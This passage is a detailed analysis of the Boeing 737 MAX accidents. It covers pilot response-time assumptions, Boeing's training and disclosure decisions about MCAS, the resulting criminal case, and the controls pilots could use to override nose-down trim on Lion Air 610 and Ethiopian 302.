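In 2015 Dehais and colleagues tested how 16 pilots from a French aerospace engineering school responded to an automation surprise. The pilots had 15 to 700 hours of experience with automated functions, with an average of 200. Air traffic control told each pilot to speed up while descending 5,000 feet at no less than 1,000 feet per minute. The automation leveled the aircraft instead, to stop it from going too fast. Only seven pilots worked out what had happened and reduced speed, after 18 seconds on average. That average leaves out the nine who never solved the problem, so it makes the group look faster than it was. When the researchers added cues that showed the conflict between the pilot's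 settings and the automation, all the pilots responded appropriately and took less time.

The pilots in that experiment were fairly inexperienced, so their times may not apply to airline crews. JATR cited a NASA study by Casner and colleagues, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), which tested qualified airline pilots who were flying regularly. These pilots took substantially longer to recognize and react to abnormal events than the FAA's guidance allows, even when they expected the event. JATR also cited FAA studies of general aviation pilots, who mostly fly smaller aircraft outside the airlines. Some of them took many seconds to recognize and respond to a malfunction, and a few took minutes.

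Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected* describes a study in which Chinese researchers compared test pilots with airline pilots, 16 in all, in three abnormal scenarios in an Airbus A320 simulator. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, the airline pilots took an average of about 43 seconds to react, compared with about 23 for the test pilots. With a sample of 16, the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction supports JATR's objection to using test-pilot guidance for airline pilots. The scenario is somewhat relevant to the MAX, where the false angle-of-attack reading also corrupted the airspeed display.

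Investigators have sometimes allowed pilots far more time than certification guidance does. After US Airways flight 1549 ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, the NTSB examined whether the crew could have glided back to an airport. It assumed a crew would need 35 seconds to recognize the bird strike, understand how much thrust they had lost and choose a course of action. Cardosi and colleagues note that this figure did not come from referenced data either. It also allows time for a harder decision than whether to switch off a trim motor.

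### Why practiced responses are faster

Most of the variation probably comes from the time spent deciding. In Boucek's alert studies, deciding took more than half of the total response time. A collision-avoidance instruction largely removes this step because the pilot doesn't have to diagnose anything. An advance warning also helps, since the pilot is already thinking about traffic when the instruction arrives. Practice has a similar effect because someone who has met the same cue many times can act on it without stopping to decide.

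When a failure is unfamiliar, the pilot first has to notice that something is wrong, then think of possible causes and look for evidence that tells them apart. JATR observed that automation can mask a failure and delay when the pilot can recognize it. Clewley and Nixon (2023), whom Cardosi and colleagues cite, found that atypical events in simulated flight led to more errors and longer response times than a random selection of safety events.

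Inside Science describes a startle as a response to something sudden, like a pistol shot, and a surprise as what happens when an event makes no sense. A startled pilot may lose a moment before carrying out a familiar procedure, while a surprised pilot may not know which procedure to use. More time helps the surprised pilot only if he or she finds the right explanation.

The stick shaker may well have startled the accident crews, but their larger problem was probably surprise, given the alerts about other faults. The test pilots in Boeing's simulator, however, were there to assess a runaway stabilizer, so they had a good idea of what to look for.

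### Would a better number help?

Changing the assumed response time from four seconds to 11 or 18 would not necessarily fix the assumption. GAMA's working group accepted that response times should be realistic, but stressed that time is not the only factor. Recognition and reaction also depend on the malfunction, the circumstances, the action required and the individual pilot. The group would still let manufacturers start from a standard time if they validated it for the specific failure, using representative pilots and allowing for surprise. This is a notable concession from a manufacturers' association, since the validation would mean more work for its members.

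Cardosi and colleagues are cautious for a different reason, which is that response times depend so heavily on the task, the setting and the group of pilots that a result from one experiment may not hold in another. This makes it hard to say how long an average airline crew would have needed to identify an MCAS failure. Neither the alert studies nor an experiment with 16 student-level pilots and a different kind of fault can establish that time.

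The same caution applies to Boeing's four-second figure, which had even less evidence to support it. Cardosi and colleagues also warn that researchers should treat simulator performance as a best case, because fatigue, workload and other conditions vary much more in real operations. If so, the measured times are more likely to be too short than too long for pilots facing the same fault on a scheduled flight. The evidence suggests that four seconds was a poor choice for an unexpected failure with no alert, though it doesn't give a correct number for MCAS.

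Aviation Week notes in Boeing's defense that the assumption followed accepted FAA standards. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, according to CBS News, and Congress now requires manufacturers to use realistic ones. JATR wanted manufacturers to validate recognition and reaction times for each failure, with all the related cockpit effects present, and wanted test pilots to wait that long before starting to recover. This would require much better data. As of February 2024, the FAA was still compiling and reviewing information on pilot performance.

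## What Boeing told pilots and trained them to do

Practice helps pilots respond faster to a failure, but Boeing sold the MAX partly on how little practice it would require. It wanted airlines that already flew the previous model, the 737 Next Generation (NG), to move their pilots to the MAX with a short computer course and no simulator session. That goal affected what Boeing put in the manuals, what it told the FAA and how it treated airlines that wanted more training. When the MAX entered service, Boeing was relying on pilots to stop an unwanted MCAS activation but had not told them that MCAS existed.

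### Common type ratings and training levels

To fly a large airliner, a pilot needs a type rating, which is a qualification for that type of aircraft. Regulators allow a common type rating for variants they consider similar enough, provided that the pilot learns the differences. The NG and the MAX share one, so an airline can schedule the same pilot on either model.

The FAA sets the minimum training in those differences on a scale from A to E:

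| Level | Typical training |
|---|---|
| A | Written material that pilots study on their own |
| B | A computer-based course or similar instruction |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular aircraft systems |
| D | Practice of maneuvers, generally in a full-flight simulator |
| E | Full training in a simulator or the aircraft, generally for differences large enough to need a separate type rating |

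The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) chooses the level. Its staff and managers are separate from those who decide whether an aircraft is airworthy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), a settlement in which Boeing accepted a statement of facts about its dealings with the AEG. The AEG publishes its decision in a Flight Standardization Board report, which also lists information about the aircraft's systems that the manufacturer must include in manuals and training for US airlines. If the AEG left a system out of the report, pilots might never read about it.

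### What Level B was worth

A pilot could complete Level B training in a few hours on a tablet. For Level D, the pilot had to go to a simulator that cost millions of dollars, and could not fly passengers in the meantime. An airline with a fleet of NGs would avoid these costs by buying the MAX, which gave it a reason not to switch to Airbus. Boeing aimed for no more than 16 hours of Level B training, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA later estimated that pilots could finish the approved course in about two hours.

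Boeing had also made financial promises that depended on the training. In December 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not, for any reason, fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. It separately agreed to reimburse direct training costs beyond ten hours if the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training. A simulator requirement would have triggered the $1 million payment only if it also stopped pilots from flying both models, though news reports often treat the payment as the price of simulator training. Southwest first ordered 150 MAX aircraft, so the payment on that order could have reached $150 million.

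The U.S. Department of Justice put Boeing's total savings from avoiding simulator training at $243.6 million, based on the company's own assessment. The two figures may overlap, so they can't simply be added together.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House committee that Level B training was "a design objective" and that the decision belonged to the FAA. But in July 2014, two years before the FAA made even a provisional decision, Boeing announced in a press release that MAX pilots would not need simulator training. Its marketing slides for one potential customer gave Level B as the maximum, with a small note that certification was still pending.

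The objective also influenced the design. In March 2014 a senior employee worried that new flight deck alerts might endanger Level B, which Boeing had already promised all its customers. The committee found that the same concern was also a reason against adding a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates speed from other measurements and gives pilots a check on the usual sensors. It might have helped the pilots on both accident flights, where the airspeed display was unreliable.

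Boeing had practical as well as financial reasons to worry about a simulator requirement. In February 2015 Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, warned that one would be "unrecoverable" for some customers because there were too few MAX simulators. Boeing promised customers that they would need very little training, but its "hazardous" rating for a runaway stabilizer depended on pilots who were trained to recognize one.

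### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

In June 2013, years before the first MAX flew, Boeing employees discussed at a meeting how to describe MCAS. According to minutes cited by the House committee, they warned that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might increase the certification and training requirements. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system and using the name MCAS only internally. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed.

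Pilots knew the speed trim system, which included MCAS, for small, routine stabilizer movements. Calling MCAS an extension of that system did not warn them that MCAS could make larger movements, which pulling back on the column would not stop.

On 30 March 2016 Forkner asked the AEG to agree to remove MCAS from the flight crew operating manual and the training course. His reasons were that pilots would not notice it working and that it operated only far outside normal flight. Boeing was extending MCAS to low speeds that same month, which made the second reason obsolete. There is no good evidence that Forkner knew about the extension in March. Prosecutors date the conspiracy from November, when he found out.

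His reasons also applied only to MCAS working as intended. A pilot who never flies close to a stall will probably never need MCAS, but a faulty sensor can activate the revised version on an ordinary climb, and the pilot needs the information for that case. Boeing omitted MCAS from the manual because it would rarely operate, which left pilots without a description of what it would do when it failed.

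### The FAA's training evaluators

In June 2015, Boeing told the AEG that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8, or 60 to 80 percent of the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to about Mach 0.2, so that it covered nearly all of the aircraft's flight speeds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Boeing told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the extension but did not tell the AEG.

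The AEG provisionally chose Level B in August 2016, on the condition that Boeing would not change the aircraft's systems significantly. Forkner knew about this condition. On 10 November, while discussing a different change to the flight controls, he told colleagues that admitting to the regulators that there was a new difference would be "a huge threat" to the Level B decision.

Five days later, Forkner encountered MCAS at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that it was "running rampant" and added, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. A senior engineer then confirmed to him that MCAS could operate outside high-speed turns.

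The AEG sent Boeing a draft of its report on 17 November. Boeing returned it on the 22nd with edits that removed a reference to MCAS, on the grounds that MCAS operated outside the normal flight envelope. In January 2017 Forkner reminded the AEG to delete the reference, giving the same reason. The AEG's report, published in July, specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS. The AEG did not learn until after the Lion Air crash that MCAS had been extended to low speeds.

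Forkner's first statement to the AEG was an honest mistake, as his colleague said. The case against him and Boeing rests on his later repeating the old explanation when he had an obvious opportunity to correct it. Boeing had told other FAA staff about the extension, which is evidence against a plan to hide it from the whole agency. But this did little to help the AEG, which relied on Boeing's technical pilots for its information.

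If the AEG had received accurate information in 2016, MCAS would probably have been in the manuals, but the FAA might still not have required simulator training. In May 2015 FAA staff thought several MAX systems other than MCAS would require simulator training, according to the House committee, but the agency eventually required none. In April 2019, after both crashes, an FAA draft still proposed Level B training for pilots learning about a redesigned MCAS.

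The AEG's report was also binding only on US airlines, and neither of the airlines whose planes crashed was American. The omission still affected their pilots because Boeing supplied manuals and training material to customers worldwide and foreign regulators often relied on the FAA's work.

### Airlines that asked for a simulator

Some airlines and regulators considered requiring more training than the FAA did. In March 2017 Forkner wrote that Boeing "will not allow" foreign regulators to require simulator training. That June he persuaded an airline not to introduce simulator training for its MAX pilots, according to the House committee. Bloomberg News later identified the airline as Lion Air.

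In emails that Congress released, he told the customer that its pilots had no reason to use a MAX simulator. He wrote that once the engines were running, the only difference in procedure concerned the landing gear handle. In messages to colleagues, he was contemptuous of the airline for asking. He boasted in December that his efforts to talk airlines out of simulator training had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

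Flight 610 crashed 16 months after the exchange with Lion Air. Whether a simulator session would have saved the aircraft depends on what the session included. Instructors who had never heard of MCAS had no reason to simulate a false angle-of-attack reading that activated it. A session on ordinary handling would have taught pilots that the MAX flew much like the NG, which Boeing was already telling them.

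The exchange is stronger evidence about Boeing's assumption that pilots would handle the failure. Lion Air, which could judge its own pilots better than Boeing could, was considering whether they needed more preparation. Boeing used its authority as the manufacturer to talk the airline out of the extra preparation, without mentioning the system that depended most on how pilots responded.

### Did pilots need to know about MCAS?

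Boeing's argument for leaving MCAS out of the manuals was that a pilot needs only to recognize unwanted stabilizer movement and run a known procedure. Many faults can cause that movement, including a stuck switch, a short circuit or a software error, and a pilot has no time to work out which one is responsible. On this view, the pilot should respond to all of them by controlling the aircraft, trimming it and using the cutout switches. Describing every possible cause would give pilots more to read, and they might remember less of what mattered.

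The flight on the night before the Lion Air crash partly supports the argument. The crew stopped MCAS with the cutout switches, although nobody on board knew what it was. But they had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat, who told them to cut power to the motor, according to the House committee.

The argument is weaker for the steps that come before the remedy. Several of them were much easier for a pilot who knew how MCAS behaved:

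| What the pilot had to work out | Knowing only the symptom and the procedure | Knowing about MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Is this stabilizer movement abnormal? | The trim wheel is turning, but speed trim also turns it during a climb | A false high angle-of-attack reading can cause a long nose-down movement once the flaps are up |
| Is it a runaway stabilizer? | The movement stops when the pilot trims, so the problem may seem to be over | It can start again five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switch |
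| Are the other alerts related? | The stick shaker and the disagreeing airspeeds seem to be separate problems | One false reading may be causing all of them |
| How far should the pilot trim back? | Far enough to make the column manageable | All the way, because the next command will add to whatever remains |
| Can anything else stop it? | The procedure gives the cutout switches | MCAS does not operate with the flaps extended |

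On flight 610, the crew extended the flaps again after the first automatic nose-down command, and MCAS stopped. When they later retracted the flaps, it resumed. The crew had no reason to connect the flaps with the failure. If they had known that MCAS operated only with the flaps retracted, they might have left them extended and gained time to think.

Pilots did not necessarily need the name "MCAS" for any of this. On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about unwanted nose-down trim caused by false angle-of-attack readings. The bulletin did not name MCAS, but it warned that the movement could last up to ten seconds, stop when the pilot trimmed, and begin again five seconds later. It also told crews to use the cutout switches. Boeing could have put the same few sentences in the original manual, which would have addressed most of the rows in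 the table without asking pilots to learn how the software worked.

Boeing was right that pilots didn't need to know the cause, but I think the best answer to its argument is that it had not accurately described the symptom to them.

 

A description was not enough to prevent the second crash. Airlines had received the bulletin four months before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, but the crew still turned to the cutout switches too late. Practice helps pilots recall what they have read when the stick shaker is going and the nose is dropping. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain of US Airways flight 1549, told Congress that pilots should first meet such situations in a simulator, not with passengers on board.

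### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US government charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the AEG. It agreed to defer prosecution for three years, and to drop the case if Boeing kept to the terms. Boeing accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.5136 billion:

- $1.77 billion to compensate airlines for the grounding, less whatever it had already paid them
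- $500 million for the families of those killed
- $243.6 million as a criminal penalty

The penalty equaled Boeing's estimated savings on simulator training, and was the lowest in a range that went up to twice that amount.

Prosecutors blamed two technical pilots, and said that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. The House committee put more emphasis on the role of management, which sought throughout the program to avoid simulator training and directed staff accordingly. The two accounts are compatible, because managers can create a strong incentive to hide a problem without telling anyone to hide it.

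Forkner was the only person prosecutors took to trial over the MAX. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud. His lawyers had argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed. The verdict did not overturn Boeing's own admissions, which concerned a different offense.

The case against the company lasted much longer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's public record of the proceedings, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed relatives of the dead, which made them crime victims under US law. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty to the original charge, but O'Connor rejected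 the plea deal in December. He objected to the deal's process for choosing an independent monitor and to the court's limited role in supervising the monitor.

The government then changed course and signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing in May 2025. In November, O'Connor granted the government's request to dismiss the charge. Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor, according to Fortune (2025).

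Families asked a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, to reverse the outcome, and it refused in March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*). The judges held that any challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended it. They also found that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 agreement. They held that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal, so they did not decide whether dropping the case was in the public interest.

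The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now considered it too late. The complaint is fair, because the appeals court never decided whether to set aside the first agreement. O'Connor had refused to do so in February 2023. The appeals court declined to rehear the case in May 2026, and the dismissal stands. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reported that payments to the victims' estates were about to begin that September from a $444.5 million fund, an average of about $1.28 million for each person killed.

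The Fifth Circuit also wrote that pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS had caused the crashes. The court was not investigating causes, and its explanation leaves out the false sensor readings and the software's repeated commands. Still, it shows how far the legal case had moved from the early suggestion that the crews had simply flown badly.

Southwest's pilots' union is separately suing Boeing, alleging that it gave false assurances about the MAX's safety during contract negotiations. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to review a Texas ruling that lets the suit proceed (Brill, 2026, *Justices Reject Boeing Bid To Weigh Union's 737 Max Suit*).

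### Simulator training for the return to service

Boeing reversed its position in January 2020 and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots before the aircraft returned to service. The FAA made the training mandatory that November. Pilots had to complete ground instruction and a full-flight simulator session before flying the MAX, even if they had flown it before the grounding.

In the simulator, pilots see MCAS activate as intended near a stall. They practice responding to a runaway stabilizer and turn the trim wheels by hand. They also fly with a false high angle-of-attack reading that begins on takeoff and makes the airspeed readings unreliable, so they face the stick shaker and the conflicting displays together. Boeing's original simulator test left out that combination.

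## How pilots could override the nose-down trim

Training and information help pilots only if the cockpit has a control that works. MAX pilots could resist unwanted nose-down trim with the control column, the electric trim switches, the cutout switches and the hand-turned trim wheels. By design, they could overrule MCAS at any moment, but each control solved only part of the problem, and using one could make another harder to use.

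Trim positions below are in units on the cockpit scale, where one unit is one degree of stabilizer angle. Neutral is 4, and lower numbers are more nose-down. Mistrim is the difference between the stabilizer's actual position and the position at which the aircraft would fly level with nobody touching the control column.

### Pulling the control column

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column raised the elevators and also operated switches that, according to EAIB, interrupted any electric trim opposing the pilot's pull or push. An ordinary runaway stabilizer therefore stopped as soon as the pilot resisted it, even if the pilot had not worked out what was wrong. According to Satcom Guru, Boeing expected the mistrim to stay at about 0.6 units, which the elevators could easily overcome.

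Boeing changed the switching module on the first officer's side so that pulling back on the control column would not stop MCAS from moving the stabilizer. The pull still raised the elevators, but the stabilizer kept moving to lower the nose.

The elevators eventually lose that contest. Both surfaces get their force from the same airflow, so the tail's tendency to push the nose down is roughly proportional to:

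V² × (A × mistrim − B × elevator angle)

V is the airspeed, and A and B are how strongly the aircraft responds to one degree of stabilizer and one degree of elevator. To hold the nose level, the pilot must make the two terms in the brackets equal, which takes an elevator angle of A/B times the mistrim. A is larger than B because the whole stabilizer pivots, while the elevators are only panels along its rear edge. Each degree of mistrim therefore takes more than a degree of elevator to counter. If the mistrim requires more elevator than is available, pulling the column all the way back does not bring the nose up.

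Pilots may tire before then. Section 25.143 of the federal aviation regulations allows a design to require up to 75 pounds of pull with both hands for a short time, but only 10 pounds over a long period. The crew of Ethiopian 302 pulled with an average of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (2020). Even if the two pilots had shared that load equally, each would have pulled 47 pounds, more than four times the long-term limit.

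The false sensor reading may have added to the force the pilots had to pull against. Near a stall, a module called elevator feel shift makes the control column much heavier to discourage the pilot from pulling further. Satcom Guru points out that this module operates along with the stall warning, so a crew with a false warning would have to pull against the extra force as well.

### The electric trim switches

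The pilots' best way to counter MCAS was to press the trim switches on their control wheels. This overrode MCAS immediately and took little strength. It also moved the stabilizer, so the pilots no longer had to pull on the column.

However, MCAS could start again five seconds later, and the FAA notes that a brief tap reset it just as a complete correction did.

The pilots' electric trim moved the stabilizer at 0.2 degrees per second, slower than MCAS, so a pilot needed about 12.5 seconds to undo a full MCAS command. MCAS could also move the stabilizer farther nose-down than the pilots could with the same motor. According to Boeing's figures in the Ethiopian interim report, the nose-down limit of the pilots' electric trim was 3.85 units with the flaps up, but the first MCAS command on Ethiopian 302 moved the stabilizer to 2.1 units.

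BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, reports that crews in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed to lighten the column, though they recognized that this was not very common in normal flight. This finding counts against the accident crews, but the simulator crews were there to investigate MCAS and knew the stabilizer was the problem.

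### The cutout switches

Pilots could keep MCAS from moving the stabilizer again only by setting the cutout switches to the cutout position and leaving them there, but this also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim.

On earlier 737s, one switch disconnected the automatic trim and the other disconnected the pilots' trim switches, so a pilot could in principle shut off the automation and keep the electric trim. On the MAX, Boeing labeled the switches "primary" and "backup" and rewired them so that moving either one removed all electric control of the stabilizer. The encyclopedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* also notes this difference from earlier models.

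The runaway stabilizer checklist told pilots to move both switches on older 737s as well as the MAX, so a crew that followed it would have lost electric trim on either model. The change mattered if they then found the trim wheel too stiff to turn. On an older 737, they could reconnect their own trim switches and leave the automatic trim off, but on the MAX they could not get their electric trim back without also reconnecting MCAS.

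After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add details about false angle-of-attack readings to the procedure. It told crews to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight, according to the NTSB. It also mentioned that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the control column before using the switches, but did not make this a separate step. A crew that skipped it would have only the trim wheel left to correct the stabilizer.

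### The hand-turned trim wheel

The trim wheels pull cables that turn a jackscrew, a long threaded rod that raises and lowers the front edge of the stabilizer. It takes about 15 turns of the wheel to move the stabilizer one unit. A pilot can also stop the electric motor from moving the stabilizer by grasping the wheel, but only while holding it.

The trim wheel becomes harder to turn as the mistrim grows, and pulling back on the column makes it even harder. Nose-down trim raises the front edge of the stabilizer, and the pilot has to screw it back down to correct the trim. But pulling on the column raises the elevators, which push down on the rear of the tail and tend to lever the front edge up. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* describes the wheel as nearly impossible to move under the loads of a runaway stabilizer.

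Air loads also rise with the square of the airspeed. At 340 knots, the MAX's maximum operating speed, they are about 2.4 times as large as at 220 knots for the same angles and air density.

In December 2019 investigators from Ethiopia, France and the United States measured the force on a Boeing test rig that reproduces the flight controls:

| Simulated condition | Force on the wheel | What the testers found |
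|---|---|---|
| On the ground | About 9 pounds | Easy to turn |
| 250 knots, in trim | About 15 pounds | Somewhat harder, but possible with one hand |
| 340 knots, in trim | 21 pounds | Jerky, and tiring over 15 turns |
| 340 knots, 1.5 units out of trim | 30 to 40 pounds | Impossible with one hand, awkward with two |

The rig could not simulate more than 1.5 units of mistrim. Ethiopian 302 was about 2.5 units out of trim and flying faster than 340 knots when the first officer tried the wheel. If the force kept rising at the same rate as between the last two rows, it would have been 45 pounds at 340 knots. That estimate is rough, but the investigators agreed that the wheel would be even harder to turn outside the normal operating range. The first officer would also have had to keep up the effort for about 40 turns.

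The wheel's stiffness surprised some of the testers. At 340 knots, they found the rig's wheel harder to turn than the one in an airline training simulator, even with the aircraft in trim. Pilots who had practiced in such a simulator might therefore have underestimated the effort required.

The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) was more favorable about the wheel. The board, a panel of experts who had not worked on the original certification, accepted a Boeing report that trimming with the wheel takes no exceptional strength within the certificated envelope, the range of conditions for which the FAA approved the aircraft. The rig tests are consistent with this because Ethiopian 302 was flying above its normal speed limit, but it means the wheel was least useful to a crew that had already partly lost control. The board also wanted pilots to learn about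 the forces involved, and had Boeing copy notes from the checklist for failed electric trim into the one for a runaway stabilizer.

### Unloading the tail

Pilots of early 737s could free a stiff trim wheel with a technique known as the roller coaster. The technique, described in Boeing's training manual for the 737-200, was to raise the nose well above the horizon, then slowly relax the pull on the column and turn the wheel while the nose fell. Relaxing the pull lowered the elevators and took some of the load off the jackscrew, so the wheel turned more easily for a few seconds. The pilots repeated the process until the aircraft was in trim.

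Manuals for later models dropped these steps. They still mentioned that turning the wheel might take two pilots and that, in extreme cases, the pilots might have to relieve the air loads. To do so, the manuals advised speeding up or slowing down toward the speed at which the aircraft would be in trim. A pilot could read that passage without realizing that it might help to stop pulling back on the control column, even with the nose already too low.

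The roller coaster also uses up altitude. When the first officer of Ethiopian 302 tried to turn the trim wheel, the aircraft was at around 10,800 feet, only about 3,100 feet above the airport it had left. The safe minimum altitude in the area was 14,000 feet. An experienced crew might have managed the maneuver there, but attempting it would have been desperate, especially for pilots who had never practiced it.

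### Lion Air 610

The Lion Air crew mainly used the trim switches. They countered the first nose-down commands with nose-up trim, then extended the flaps, which stopped MCAS for almost two minutes.

After the pilots retracted the flaps, more than 20 nose-down trim commands followed, on average at least one every 18 seconds. The pilots kept up until the last few, when the stabilizer moved too far for them to recover. According to KNKT, the captain had handed control to the first officer shortly before the end without explaining how much nose-up trim the aircraft needed. The first officer did not apply enough.

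The electric trim worked for most of the flight, but only while the pilot flying fully corrected each MCAS command. Unlike MCAS, the pilots could tire, and a pilot handing over control had to tell the other what he had been doing.

The crew on the previous night had also countered several nose-down commands with electric trim before using the cutout switches. The captain then switched the trim motor back on, but the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed, which shows that the manual trim wheel could be adequate. However, they had trimmed back before disconnecting the motor, so they probably had a much smaller correction to make by hand.

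### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches much sooner, 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, but before they had brought the aircraft back into trim. The two Ethiopian reports give this sequence, with times in UTC:

| Time | Event | Stabilizer afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 05:39:23 | The autopilot engages for about half a minute and trims nose-down | 4.6 units |
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS command, lasting 9 seconds | 2.1 |
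| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | Second MCAS command, which the captain cuts short after about 7 seconds | Further nose-down |
| 05:40:28 | The captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | The crew uses the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | Third MCAS command, with the motor disconnected | 2.3 |
| 05:41:47 | The first officer suggests trimming by hand, then tries and reports that it is not working | About 2.3 |
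| 05:43:11 | The recorder shows two short nose-up inputs, so the motor has power again | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth MCAS command, lasting about 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recording ends | |

The captain's nine-second correction undid the second command, but most of the first one remained. At the pilots' trim rate, returning the stabilizer to its position before MCAS activated would have taken about 12 more seconds. The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches as soon as the captain stopped trimming, and the captain agreed. The switches stopped MCAS, which was the purpose of the procedure, but they also removed the easiest way to finish the correction.

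According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB argued that a crew following the procedure would have used electric trim to relieve the force on the control column. That is a reasonable reading of the FAA's order, but the order did not require a crew to trim the aircraft fully before disconnecting the trim motor. These pilots were also hearing repeated ground-proximity warnings as they decided.

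For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots had to pull on the column to hold the nose up. It rose when both of them pulled and fell when only one did, so the captain needed the first officer's help even while the first officer was trying to turn the trim wheel. The first officer tried the wheel for only a few seconds before the captain asked him to help with the column again.

At 05:43:08 the captain said "put them up", and the cockpit voice recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches. No recorder tracks the switches' position directly, but the flight recorder registers the pilots' trim commands only when both switches are in the normal position. The two trim commands that followed are therefore strong evidence that the crew had restored power. They also tried to engage the autopilot but failed.

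Restoring power went against the FAA's order, but the pilots had already tried the method it left them, turning the trim wheel by hand, and it had failed. The trim switches could still have helped. The pilots made two inputs with them, and nobody knows why both were so short. Ten seconds passed between the first input and the next MCAS command. Holding the switch nose-up for that long would have moved the stabilizer about two units at the normal rate, most of the way back into trim, and MCAS could not have acted while the pilot held the switch.

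The last MCAS command left no margin. As it ended, the crew's pull weakened from 100 to 78 pounds over three and a half seconds. In that time the nose fell from half a degree above the horizon to almost eight degrees below it. The pilots then pulled harder, but the dive steepened. (EAIB gives their greatest calculated force as 110 pounds in one passage and 180 in another.)

### How much the high thrust mattered

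The engines stayed close to takeoff power throughout the flight. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, should have reduced it during the climb. But the false sensor reading corrupted the altitude and airspeed data it depended on, so the autothrottle stopped receiving valid targets. There was no alert for this, and the only sign was a small display that still showed the mode "ARM" instead of changing to "N1".

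BEA lists the captain's failure to reduce thrust as a contributing factor. In its view, excessive speed and insufficient trim together made the forces on the column and the wheel unmanageable. It also faults the crew's actions before MCAS activated, when the procedures for a stall warning and for unreliable airspeed both called for disconnecting the autothrottle. The airspeed checklist would also have had them set a lower thrust.

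EAIB blamed only MCAS and its "unrecoverable activation system", as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. BEA objected that the contributing factors EAIB listed also all concerned MCAS.

The Ethiopian investigators' simulator tests give some idea of what a lower speed would have done. They set the stabilizer at 2.5 units, close to its position on the accident flight, and had pilots try the wheel at three speeds:

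| Airspeed | Mistrim | Turns needed to correct it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 knots | 4.3 units | 64.5 | Barely moved, less than one turn |
| 250 knots | 3.7 units | 55.5 | Did not move |
| 300 knots | 2.8 units | 42 | Did not move |

Slowing down reduces the air loads but increases the mistrim, because an aircraft needs more nose-up trim at lower speeds. The two effects partly cancel out. At 220 knots the trim wheel was still almost immovable, and it needed 50% more turns than at 300 knots. With the stabilizer so far nose-down, the aircraft would have been in trim only well above its speed limit, so following the manuals' advice to fly toward the in-trim speed would have meant accelerating. In another session, pilots tried and failed to return for landing using the elevators alone and adjusting the thrust by hand.

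These results weaken the claim that reducing thrust late in the flight would have freed the trim wheel. The aircraft was already flying at 332 knots when the crew disconnected the trim motor. By the time they restored power to it, the speed had reached about 367 knots, which would have raised the air loads by only about 22 percent. Cutting thrust would also have tended to lower the nose, because the engines hang below the wings.

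BEA's case is stronger for the first two minutes. If the crew had reduced thrust soon after takeoff, MCAS would have activated at a lower speed and they would have had more time to trim. But the evidence about their speed was confusing. The captain's display read too low and marked the speed as dangerously slow, while the stick shaker warned of a stall. Later the overspeed warning sounded. Both pilots remarked on the speed, but neither reduced the thrust. I think the high thrust made the emergency considerably worse, but the stabilizer's position when the crew disconnected the motor mattered more.

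How pilots could override the nose-down trim was still partly unresolved when the MAX returned to service. In November 2020 the FAA's advisory board still wanted Boeing to consider adding an autothrottle-disconnect step to the checklist for failed electric trim.

### Formal and practical authority

An operator has formal authority to override automation if the design includes a control for stopping or reversing it. Pilots of the MAX had this, and it is largely what section 25.672 of the regulations requires. An operator has practical authority if he or she can use that control to return the system to a safe state under the conditions that the failure creates. Four tests help to tell the two apart:

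1. The control still works when the automation has failed, including after the failure has had some time to develop.
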